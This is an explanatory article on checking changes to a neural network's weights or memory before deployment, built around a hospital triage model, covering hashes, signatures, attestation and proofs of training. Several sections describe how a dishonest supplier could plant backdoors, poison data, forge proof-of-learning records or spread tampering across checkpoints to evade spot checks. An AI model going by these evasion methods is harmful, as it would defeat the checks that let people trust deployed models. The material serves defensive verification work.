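# Verifying changes to a neural network's weights or memory before they take effect

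## What an update check accepts, rejects and assumes

An update is any change to a trained neural network's weights or stored memory after someone has approved the model for use. Verifying an update means checking the change before it takes effect and keeping the approved model in use if the check fails.

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of stored numbers called weights. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) defines a network as a function fixed by its architecture and weights. A training step is a second function that takes the current weights and a batch of data and returns new weights. Honest training and sabotage both have this form, since each replaces one list of numbers with another. Berghoff adds that the new weights generally don't support reliable conclusions about what happened during training,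 so a check needs evidence besides the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset, and it may change every weight. A variant that needs fewer computing resources, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold 65,536 numbers. The adapter is small to store and send, but adding the product can still change all 16.8 million entries.

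Some systems also have an external memory, which is a database of documents or notes stored outside the weights. Software looks up entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. A new entry can therefore change the model's answers without changing its weights, so adding one also counts as an update.

### The gate

The approved model now in service is the incumbent, and the changed model that would replace it is the candidate. A gate is a rule that takes both, together with some evidence $E$, and returns a decision:

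$$G(M_{\text{incumbent}}, M_{\text{candidate}}, E) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}.$$

The evidence might be a signature, a mathematical proof or a table of test scores. If the check accepts the candidate, the candidate goes into service. Otherwise, the incumbent stays. For a memory, the incumbent is the current store and the candidate is that store with the new entry added.

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), on intrusion detectors that retrain as network traffic changes, places the update check after the trigger for retraining and before the new model replaces the old one. By the time the check runs, the money for training the candidate has already been spent and rejection cannot recover it, so the decision should depend only on the costs and benefits of deployment.

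A gate's strength depends largely on how it handles details, such as a test that nobody ran or a current model that changed during testing. The release gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), built for a 4-billion-parameter model, requires all four of its checks to pass and counts an unmeasured check as failed. Only a candidate trained from the current model may replace it, and the system moves the "default" label to the candidate only if that label still points to the release the gate compared it with. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) proposes a design, not yet implemented, in which each request must also be handled by one coherent version, with no mixture of old state and new weights.

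### A hospital and its triage model

One example will serve for every method that follows. A hospital runs an approved triage model, which reads a nurse's notes and vital signs and assigns each arriving patient a level of urgency. A supplier takes a copy, fine-tunes it on newer patient records and sends back a version that it describes as better with chest pain. Before the hospital installs this candidate, it may ask:

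- Is the file about to load exactly the one that the hospital's reviewers approved?
- Did it come from the training that the supplier describes?
- How far did the weights move?
- Does it keep required behaviour, such as giving signs of a stroke the highest urgency?
- Where did its decisions change, and did any change outside chest pain?
- If the model goes on learning in service, will its later changes stay within bounds?

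Passing one kind of check rarely shows that an update would pass another. A file can match what the reviewers approved and still contain a fault they missed. A very small change to the weights can still flip a decision on an input near a decision boundary. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes proofs that an update stays within a declared limit on weight change, but states that compliance does not guarantee correct or benign behaviour. Berghoff's scheme shows which data went into training, but he says someone must still check whether the data were good.

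*MedAdaptAgent* (2026) describes a real counterpart to this example in medical imaging, an automatic system that adapts imaging models to new sites and applies an "Evidence Gate" before deployment. The gate compares the candidate with the original model case by case if the site has labelled cases, and otherwise uses signals from the predictions themselves. Without labelled cases, it rejects image segmentations that are empty, badly fragmented or implausibly large or small, and marks any update it accepts as resting on estimated performance. This marking is worth copying because an update accepted without labelled cases has much less evidence behind it.

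### Terms from cryptography

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US standards institute, lists three properties of an approved hash function. The one that matters most here is collision resistance: finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. The hospital can store the hash of the approved weights and recompute it each time it loads the model. (A Merkle tree, or hash tree, extends this to checking one piece of a large file without the rest.)

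A hash alone does not identify the sender, and an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash posted beside it. NIST's *Digital Signatures* states that a digital signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody modified them afterwards. The hospital uses the supplier's signature to confirm that the candidate left the supplier in this exact form. It can also show the signature to a third party, such as a court, as evidence that the supplier signed.

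A commitment is a published value that fixes data in advance. Shang and colleagues write it as $\mathrm{Com}(W; r)$, where $W$ is the weights and $r$ is a secret random value. They assume that it is binding, meaning the supplier cannot later replace $W$, and hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about $W$. In the example, the supplier commits to the candidate before the hospital draws its test cases, so the supplier cannot tune the model to them.

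A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The supplier could use one to show that the weights changed by no more than an agreed amount, while keeping the weights secret.

Two further terms describe how well any gate does its job, cryptographic or otherwise. Let $P$ be the property that the gate is meant to establish, for instance "at least 92% correct on this hospital's patients". The gate is sound with error $\delta$ if, for every candidate that lacks $P$,

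$$\Pr[G = \text{accept}] \le \delta.$$

A gate is complete if it accepts the candidates that have $P$, always or with a stated high probability. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. At the hospital, an unsound gate could install a bad triage model, and an incomplete one could leave patients with the older model when a better one was available.

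### Hoeffding's bound

Many gates rest on an average over test cases, so the hospital has to know how far an average can mislead. Suppose it draws $N$ past cases at random and gives the candidate a score $Z_i$ between 0 and 1 on each, say 1 for the right urgency level and 0 for a wrong one. It observes the average $\bar Z$ but cares about $\mu$, the expected score over the whole population of cases. Hoeffding's inequality, proved in 1963, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$

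$$\mu \ge \bar Z - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For a sample of $N = 10{,}000$ cases and an error probability of $\delta = 1\%$, the margin is $\sqrt{4.605/20{,}000} \approx 0.0152$, or about 1.5 percentage points. If a candidate scores 94.0% on the sample, we can be 99% confident that its accuracy on the population is at least about 92.5%. With only 100 cases, the margin is about 15 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

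*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Hoeffding's bound requires knowing only the range of the scores, not how they are distributed. This generality makes the margin wide. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) develops bounds that also use the observed variance, which reduces the margin to roughly 0.9 points for a model at 94% on 10,000 cases. When two models are compared, the difference between their scores on a case runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, so Hoeffding's margin doubles from about 1.5 points to about 3.

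A busy hospital could easily break the conditions this bound depends on. The hospital must draw the cases independently from the population it cares about, after the candidate is fixed. It must also choose $N$ in advance and look at the results only once, because repeated looks require a different kind of bound, called anytime-valid. Even when the bound holds, it covers only the average, so a model can fail every patient with a rare condition and lose only a fraction of a point.

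The bound also doesn't determine how much loss is tolerable. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) advises setting tolerances by what they mean in the application, not by the measured uncertainty of the candidate being considered for release. If a hospital widens its tolerance from 1 point to 3 because the test came out at 2.5, the check no longer limits which updates it can release.

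### What soundness can rest on

Soundness always rests on something, and "verified" means different things depending on what that is.

An update check can rest on computational hardness, the assumption that some computations are too hard to carry out in practice. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) distinguishes interactive proofs, in which an invalid proof passes with only a tiny probability, from arguments, in which "proofs" of false statements may exist but take an impractical amount of computing power to find. Hashes rely on the same kind of assumption as arguments. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share a fingerprint, and the hash is secure only while nobody can find such a collision. This assumption can fail over time. The hash function SHA-1 became a US standard in 1995, researchers announced a serious attack on its collision resistance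 in 2005, and NIST plans to complete the move away from it by the end of 2030. Quantum computers could similarly threaten signatures, and in August 2024 the United States approved two signature standards designed to resist them. An approval record that must last for decades therefore needs a plan for replacing its cryptography.

A program can use a neural network's weights to compute bounds that provably contain the network's output for every input in a given set. These bounds don't depend on chance or on assumptions about an attacker's computing power. They hold only for the inputs, weights and arithmetic that the proof covers, so they guarantee nothing about an input outside the set.

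Guarantees from random sampling, such as Hoeffding's, always carry some probability of error. Sampling can also be used to audit a training record by recomputing a few randomly chosen segments, but the chance of catching a falsified one can be low. In Berghoff's example, a verifier rechecks 50 of 2,500 segments, and an attacker who has falsified 5 escapes notice about 90% of the time. To cut that to 1%, the verifier would have to recompute about 1,500 segments. Retries also raise the chance of accepting a bad update. If a supplier submits 100 different bad candidates and each faces a fresh test with a 1% error, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as 63%. Statistical checks therefore have to allow for retries, which hardly matter for cryptographic checks because their error probabilities are usually so small.

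The last basis for an update check is trust in hardware or people. A chip may sign a report of which program it ran, but the report's reliability depends on the chip's design and the secrecy of its key. Similarly, a check that uses a clinician's labels for its test cases assumes those labels are correct. Even strongly cryptographic schemes require some trust. The scheme by Shang and colleagues needs no trusted hardware, but it assumes that the provider of the original model is trusted and that the verifier chooses a sensible limit on weight change.

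Most practical gates combine several bases for accepting an update. A hospital that accepts a signed file because it did well on 10,000 cases relies on the signature scheme, the sampling and the people who labelled the cases, and a flaw in any of these can let a bad model through. For this reason, *Adaptive Domain Models* proposes recording the premises of each piece of evidence and the artifact it covers, and keeping the meanings of structural proofs, numerical ranges and statistical records separate.

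### Accident, dishonesty and tampering

How useful a basis is depends on what the hospital fears. The most ordinary danger is an accident, in which an honest supplier trains the model for one purpose and changes it elsewhere without noticing. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measured this on two language models, Qwen and Llama, after four ordinary updates in a row, covering medical, legal and policy material and a set of edited facts. Outside the areas the updates were supposed to affect, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions and 41.1% of Llama's had changed. Random sampling is well suited to failures on this scale, because nobody has arranged for the faults to avoid the sample and a few hundred cases would reveal them.

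A dishonest supplier is much harder to catch. Shang and colleagues assume a supplier who has full access to the original weights and may poison the training data or edit the weights directly. The supplier's aims include removing safety training or planting a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen trigger. If the trigger is an odd phrase found in one case in a million, a random sample of 10,000 cases has about a 1% chance of containing it. Hoeffding's bound still holds, because the average is good and the harmful cases are too rare to change it much. A supplier may also lie about which model an update came from, and *Certifying Model Upgrades* warns that a version name or a shared architecture is not enough to establish that one model descends from another. The hospital therefore needs evidence that the supplier cannot fake, and probably a limit on what the supplier may change.

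In transit tampering, an outsider alters an honest supplier's file on its way to the hospital. A signature protects against this almost completely, provided that the supplier's signing key stays secret and the hospital obtained the matching public key by a reliable route. It does not help against the other two threats, because a careless or dishonest supplier can put a valid signature on a bad model.

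## Hashes and signatures that identify the approved weights

A signature stops tampering in transit only if the supplier signs every file that can affect the model's answers and the hospital checks the signature before it loads the model. A released model is usually a folder of such files, which may include the weights (split over several files), a configuration file that fixes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the network reads.

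### From release to loading

The supplier prepares a release in three steps:

1. It computes a hash $h_i = H(f_i)$ of every file $f_i$.
2. It writes a manifest $m$, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m)$, and sends the files, the manifest and the signature together.

The hospital's loading program then works in the opposite direction:

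1. It checks that $\sigma$ is a valid signature on $m$ from the signer the hospital expects.
2. It recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest.
3. It loads the model only if both checks pass and no file is missing or extra.

The program checks the manifest's signature first because anyone could have written an unverified manifest. It must also refuse a model with no signature, or an attacker could get past the check by deleting the signature.

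If both checks pass, the hospital has exactly the files that the holder of the key signed. This depends on the security of the hash function and the signature scheme, the secrecy of the key, and the integrity of the checking program. To swap a file, an outsider must find a second file with the same hash as the one already signed. A dishonest supplier has an easier task because it can create two files with the same hash in advance, a harmless one for the reviewers and a harmful one for delivery. A collision-resistant hash function prevents both attacks. A hash function with known collisions is therefore unfit for approvals, even if nobody can yet find a match for a given file.

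The hospital also needs a record of its own approval. After the review, it can sign the same manifest with its own key and set the loading program to require both signatures.

### The formats in use

The most developed standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that sits beside the model and doesn't alter the model's own files. It contains a list of those files with their hashes, an optional section for annotations and one signature over the whole manifest. Because a single signature covers everything, an attacker can't combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, even if the supplier signed both.

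Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers inside the file. The innermost is the manifest. An envelope joins the manifest to its signature, and an outer bundle adds what the recipient needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

Long-lived signing keys are hard to manage, so Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces them with a login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the supplier's engineer or training pipeline proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a list from which entries can't be removed unnoticed. The hospital tells the checking tool which identity should have signed the model, because a valid signature from someone else doesn't show that the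 supplier approved it. The tool checks the signature, the identity and a short proof that the log contains the entry.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used the OpenSSF method since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its catalogue. A customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the open-source checking tool. The published steps fetch the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace both. A customer can guard against this by getting the certificate, or at least its fingerprint, through a separate channel. The catalogue also offers a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The customer checks that copy against NVIDIA's certificate, so a pass establishes that NVIDIA published it, but not that Meta signed it.

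Adoption is less advanced outside NVIDIA's catalogue. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it. PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) lists a version of the tool that Red Hat released in April 2026 as a technology preview. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the open-source package "alpha", although four months earlier Maruseac and colleagues had called the format ready for adoption.

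### Checking one layer with a Merkle tree

A manifest of whole files is too coarse for some questions. The hospital may want to check one layer of the network, which is one stage of its computation with its own block of weights, without rehashing everything else. A Merkle tree makes this possible. Take a model with four layers, $L_1$ to $L_4$. The supplier hashes each layer to get $h_1, \dots, h_4$ and then hashes the results in pairs, where $\|$ means placing one value after another:

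$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad r = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}).$$

The last value, $r$, is the root, and the supplier signs only that. Suppose the hospital holds the signed root and wants to check its copy of layer 3. It needs two more hashes, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. It hashes its copy of the layer to get $h_3'$, combines that with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}'$, and combines $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}'$ to get a root $r'$. If $r' = r$, layer 3 is the one the supplier signed. The hospital doesn't need layers 1, 2 or 4, and it doesn't have to trust whoever sent the two extra hashes, because finding false values that still lead to $r$ would mean finding a collision.

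The saving grows with the size of the tree. With 1,024 leaves, a check needs 10 extra hashes, or 320 bytes with 32-byte hashes. Updates also take little computation. If only layer 3 changes, the supplier recomputes just $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and $r$. Transparency logs use the same construction to prove that they contain an entry.

Layer hashes also give the hospital an exact test of a common claim about fine-tuning, that some layers were left unchanged. If the supplier says it froze the first 30 layers and trained only the last two, the candidate's first 30 hashes must match the incumbent's. The hashes can't be used to measure how much the other two layers changed, because altering a single bit produces an unrelated hash. As of version 1.1.1, Sigstore's package hashes files or pieces of files but not individual layers, so this check needs other software.

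### Hashing weights on the GPU

Hashing a large model takes time, so an operator may be tempted to check it only once, after download. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor (CPU). Some systems also move weights from storage straight into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model, bypassing the point where a conventional tool would hash them. The paper's software, also called Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive.

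Sentry cuts the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. This is difficult because common machine-learning software scatters a model's layers around GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to handle this scattering.

| Layout | How it reads the weights | Extra memory for GPT2-XL (8,623 MB) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all layers into one continuous stretch of memory, then hashes that | 8,623 MB | One hash for the model |
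| Per-layer | Builds a tree for each layer, then combines the roots | 54 MB | One hash per layer and one for the model |
| In-place | Uses a lookup table to find each layer and hashes it where it lies | 54 MB | One hash for the model |

In-place hashing was the fastest in most tests, at 11 to 269 times the speed of the CPU. A 269-fold speed-up would cut a 26-second hash to about a tenth of a second, short enough to repeat at every load. The gain depends heavily on the hash function. With SHA-256, a common choice for signing models, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times faster across the three layouts, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The baseline was sequential hashing on a 64-core machine. A parallel tree hash could have used more of those cores, so part of the gain probably comes from the tree rather than the GPU.

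Per-layer hashing was usually the slowest, and the time it takes depends more on the number of layers than on the number of weights. It took longer on ResNet152, an image model with 60 million weights in 932 layers, than on VGG19, which has 143 million weights in 38 layers. Signing added little time in any layout, about 9 milliseconds for a single hash and 38 for all of ResNet152's layer hashes. For the hospital, the per-layer layout is worth the extra time only if someone will compare the layers.

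Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds the block hashes together instead of pairing them in a tree. It treats each block's hash as 32 numbers of 16 bits and adds them position by position, discarding any carry:

$$D = \sum_{i} h(M_i) \bmod 2^{16}.$$

To replace a block, the supplier subtracts the old block's hash and adds the new one. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so the GPU can add each layer's result as soon as it is ready. But this also means that an attacker could swap blocks $A$ and $B$ and change what the network computes without changing $h(A) + h(B)$. Sentry therefore attaches each block's position before hashing. The original order then gives $h(1\|A) + h(2\|B)$ and the swapped order gives $h(1\|B) + h(2\|A)$, which will differ unless someone has found a collision.

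Gan and Ghodsi write that they attach each block's index, but their pseudocode for the per-layer version attaches only the layer's number. Software that followed the pseudocode literally would let an attacker rearrange blocks within a layer. An additive hash also needs a longer output than a tree for the same security, because an attacker who can vary many blocks has many ways to reach a given sum. Before relying on an additive hash, a hospital should ask for a security estimate at Sentry's output length of 64 bytes. The tree version avoids both problems and is fast enough for most purposes.

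The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL. NVIDIA's signed copy of Llama 3.1 takes up 131 GB, about 15 times as much, and wouldn't fit on the 48 GB GPU they used for most of their measurements. They also ran the direct path from storage to GPU in a compatibility mode that still passes data through CPU memory, so they didn't measure the direct path's full benefit.

### Hard cases for a valid signature

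If a model already contains a backdoor when the supplier signs it, the hash and signature checks still pass. Google (2025) describes the purpose of signing as letting users verify that they have exactly the model that the developers created, which in this case includes the backdoor. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern's sabotage of internal models at ByteDance as something that authenticity checks could prevent. These checks work if the saboteur alters a signed model, but sabotage during training happens before signing, so the hospital has to find it by testing.

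A thief who steals the supplier's signing key can produce signatures that the hospital cannot tell from real ones. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave less to steal, and a forged release has to appear in its log under the supplier's name, where the supplier can notice it. Sigstore's documentation tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity, but even a supplier that does so finds out only after the signature exists, and perhaps after a customer has installed the model. A thief who steals the supplier's login can also request a certificate in its name. If the supplier keeps a conventional key, it should store the key in a hardware device, which Sigstore's tool supports. Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory to sign there, which may not be worth the risk to save a few milliseconds per release. The hospital's best defence is probably to require its own second signature,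 because a thief with only the supplier's key then can't install anything.

A signature check can also accept an old version that has been withdrawn. Suppose the hospital withdrew version 3 of the triage model because it missed strokes, and now runs version 4. If an attacker or a faulty script puts version 3 back, its signature and the hospital's own approval of it are both still valid. This is called a rollback attack. Short-lived certificates don't prevent it, because Sigstore deliberately keeps signatures checkable after the certificate has expired.

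To stop a rollback, the loading program has to know which version is current. The signed manifest can include a version number, and the program can keep the highest number it has accepted in storage that an attacker can't rewrite and refuse anything lower. Alternatively, the hospital can sign a short statement containing the current manifest's hash and an expiry date, which limits how long an attacker can replay the statement. The hospital will sometimes want to return to an old version, for example after a bad update, and should then sign a new authorisation for that version, which leaves a record. A signature alone doesn't provide any of these protections. Maruseac and colleagues list the model version among the details they hope to add to the format, in work with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a step towards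 tamper-proof records of such details.

Weights can also change between the check and their use. If a loading program hashes the file on disk and then opens it again to load it, an attacker with write access can swap the file between the two reads. The program can prevent this by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and loading those same bytes. Sentry goes further and hashes the weights in the GPU memory from which the model will run. It does not protect them after that, since Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering before the weights reach GPU memory and assume that the user's own software is sound. A hospital could rehash the weights at intervals while the model runs, but an attacker who controlled the machine could alter the program that does the hashing.

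The last case involves no attacker. Large models are expensive to run, so engineers often quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. With a step size of 0.01, for instance, a weight of 0.2137 becomes 0.21. The hospital may have approved the full model and then quantized it to fit its own hardware. The converted file has a different hash, so the supplier's signature doesn't cover it, and published work has shown that a model's behaviour can differ after conversion. The hospital should therefore test, approve and sign the converted file. NVIDIA likewise signs each version in its catalogue separately, including a copy of one vision model that it pruned (removed weights from) and converted to another format. Some software quantizes a model while loading it, so the file on disk passes its check but the machine runs different weights. The simplest remedy is to convert once,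 save the result and load only that. Similarly, approving a LoRA adapter means little unless the manifest also identifies the exact base model to which the hospital adds it.

### Hardware attestation

If the supplier runs the model instead of the hospital, the hospital never sees the files, and a signature on them is no evidence of what the supplier's server has loaded. Hardware attestation addresses this with a security chip in the server. The chip records hashes, called measurements, of the software as it starts and signs a report of them with a key that never leaves the chip. The hospital's computer checks the report against the measurements it expects and sends patient data only if they match.

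The largest public example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designed it for privacy, but it also controls which updates can be used. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to that code while the server is running. Apple publishes the measurements of every release in a transparency log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's reported measurements against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers that match can read it. If Apple installed an unlogged update on a server, users' devices would not send it any data.

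Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outside researchers download the software of each release, check that Apple's log is consistent and start a release on their own Mac. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging it, and devices accept the release in the meantime.

Users still have to trust Apple a great deal. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could, in principle, certify a server that doesn't behave as reported. It addresses this partly through procedures, photographing components during manufacture, rechecking servers on arrival and having an outside observer monitor the process. Ernst & Young also examined Apple's controls under standards that require "reasonable assurance", and Apple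 (2026) published the report. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on people and institutions rather than cryptography.

Attestation also identifies the compiled program, not the source code Apple built it from. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from source and compare the results. They also found that the servers behaved differently from the published code. The code checks the signature on one of the tokens that authorise a request, but the servers accepted tokens whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. Tokens that were supposed to work only once worked between two and five times. These faults didn't let the researchers get past attestation or skip authorisation entirely, but they do mean that reading the source code is a poor substitute for testing the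 service.

Apple extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). This added to the list of trusted parties, because the system there depends on security hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components able to leak user data must pass attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor shouldn't be enough to expose that data. It also said that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

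Attestation can fail more simply if the measurements leave something out. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post from flyingpenguin, says that Trail of Bits audited a comparable system at WhatsApp and found eight serious faults that each allowed attestation to pass with an incomplete measurement. This account is second-hand and concerns a different company's system, but the hospital faces the same risk. Apple writes that its attestation includes all code on the server, and that model files have the same integrity protection as the code. A hospital buying such a service should ask whether the signed report covers the hash of the weights, because a report on the program alone would stay the same if the supplier changed the model.

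## Proofs that an update came from the stated training

A signature identifies who released the candidate, but it gives no evidence of how the weights came about. Suppose the supplier states that it took the hospital's approved triage model and trained it on 40,000 recent patient records. To check this, the hospital needs the statement in an exact form. Let $W_0$ be the incumbent's weights, $B_t$ the batch of records used at step $t$, $s_t$ the random numbers used at that step, and $T$ the training step with all its settings. The supplier claims that

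$$W_{t+1} = T(W_t, B_t, s_t) \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, k-1, \qquad W_k = W_{\text{candidate}}.$$

A proof of training is evidence that all $k$ equations hold for a starting model, data and procedure that the supplier fixed in advance. If the supplier could choose the procedure $T$ afterwards, it could make the equations hold for any weights by defining $T$ as "overwrite the weights with these".

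### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The model's history matters even though the hospital can test the finished model, because a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from every examination that is feasible in practice. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

Their most general result concerns an examiner who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A trainer can backdoor any classifier so that this examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption the hospital already relies on when it checks files.

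The result for an examiner who also has the weights and the training data is narrower. It covers models trained with random Fourier features, a method that draws one layer at random and trains only what comes after it. It also assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard to solve in practice. Under that assumption, the theorem rules out any general method for finding every backdoor by inspecting weights. It doesn't cover the transformer networks used in today's language models, so it doesn't show that a given language model could hide a backdoor this well.

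In this second result, the dishonest trainer uses clean data and the standard algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training that let the supplier choose $s_t$ freely would therefore accept the backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that the trainer prove it drew them properly. The hospital could pick the random seed after the supplier has committed to the data and the code.

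### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the results. In Berghoff's 2020 scheme, the supplier builds a Merkle tree and signs its root. The tree covers everything that determines the outcome: the starting weights, the settings of the training step, the hashes of the data and the list of items used at each step. The verifier then trains from the same starting weights and checks that the final weights match the supplier's.

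A full re-run takes as much computation as the original training, and the verifier needs all the data. It may still be the best choice for a small update. Fine-tuning a small triage model can take hours rather than months, and the hospital could pay an independent laboratory to repeat it, if the laboratory may lawfully see the patient records.

For larger runs, Berghoff adds checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier picks some intervals at random after the supplier has signed the root, and the supplier hands over the data for those intervals only. Suppose there are $n$ intervals, of which the supplier forged $f$ and the verifier re-runs $c$. The forgery escapes if all $c$ come from the $n-f$ honest ones, which happens with probability

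$$\binom{n-f}{c} \Big/ \binom{n}{c} \;\approx\; (1 - f/n)^{c}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{c}$ is the number of ways to choose $c$ intervals from $n$. If the verifier checks 50 of 1,000 intervals, a supplier who forged 100 escapes only about 0.5% of the time, but a supplier who forged one escapes 95% of the time. To catch a single forged interval with 99% probability, the verifier would have to re-run 990 of the 1,000. One forged interval may be all the supplier needs, since it can train honestly for the other 999 and swap in different weights during that one. Berghoff describes a version that is harder to spot, in which the supplier understates how many steps an interval contained and uses the extra steps to train on a large amount of poisoned data.

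*Ensuring Trustworthy Neural Network Training via Blockchain* (Navarro, Standing and colleagues, 2023) describes a system developed at Boise State University in which an algorithm flags training intervals with unusually large weight changes and verifiers re-train those intervals. A blockchain records the training and checking, which prevents anyone from editing the record later but doesn't ensure that the supplier's original submission is true.

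Berghoff had already pointed out that an attacker could respond to this kind of targeting by also altering the neighbouring checkpoints, so that one large jump becomes several ordinary-looking changes. But spreading a jump over ten intervals lowers the chance that it escapes 50 random checks from 95% to about 60%. A verifier should therefore check some intervals at random as well as the suspicious ones.

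### Rounding differences between machines

Berghoff's scheme assumes that repeating a training step gives exactly the same weights. On real hardware it often doesn't, because computers round the result of every addition and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

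A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different GPU models split it differently. Some operations give different results between runs even on the same chip. Each training step starts from the rounded results of the previous one, so tiny rounding differences can grow. An honest supplier and an honest verifier may therefore end up with different weights and unrelated hashes.

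The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the best-known scheme based on recomputation, does this. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier repeats the training between the checkpoints where the weights changed most, and accepts if its results are close enough to the recorded ones. The scheme was originally designed to let trainers show that they had done the work of training a model, for instance in an ownership dispute.

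Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, constructed false records that passed the proof-of-learning check and took less computation to produce than real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who include several of the scheme's inventors, described forgeries that took even less computation and worked across different settings of the verifier in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They concluded that nobody could make the scheme provably robust without a better theoretical understanding of how neural networks train. An accepted record is therefore weak evidence that the stated training took place if the supplier is willing to forge one.

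Each re-run starts from the supplier's own checkpoint, so a supplier can also stay just inside the tolerance in each of 1,000 intervals and let the deviations accumulate. The hospital would have to choose a tolerance that is safe for the whole run, which is much harder than choosing one that is safe for a single interval.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the tolerance instead. It introduces a library of reproducible operators, which are versions of a neural network's basic operations that fix the order of every addition. Different GPUs then produce identical bits, so the verifier can compare hashes exactly. The computation is slower because each chip can no longer use the order of operations that runs fastest on it.

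Exact results also allow refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same training job to two or more providers. The client accepts the result if their final hashes match. Otherwise, a referee compares their records to find the first step at which they differ, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes that operation to see who is wrong. By halving the range each time, the referee can find the first differing step in a million-step run in about 20 comparisons. The referee's work takes so little computation that the hospital could do it on an ordinary computer.

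The guarantee requires at least one honest provider, so it offers no protection if they all collude. The client also pays for the training at least twice, and every provider sees the data. The hospital must therefore find a second company that has no ties to the supplier and that it trusts with patient records.

### Spot checks with a trusted component

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, cover a harder case, in which the client pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights the client may never see. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the training record into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The provider commits to hashes of the weights and the other numbers at the edges of each block. After training, the client picks blocks to check. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that can attest to the code it runs, repeats those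 blocks on the provider's premises and reports whether the results match. The enclave's memory can hold four layers of a language model, though it may not hold the whole model.

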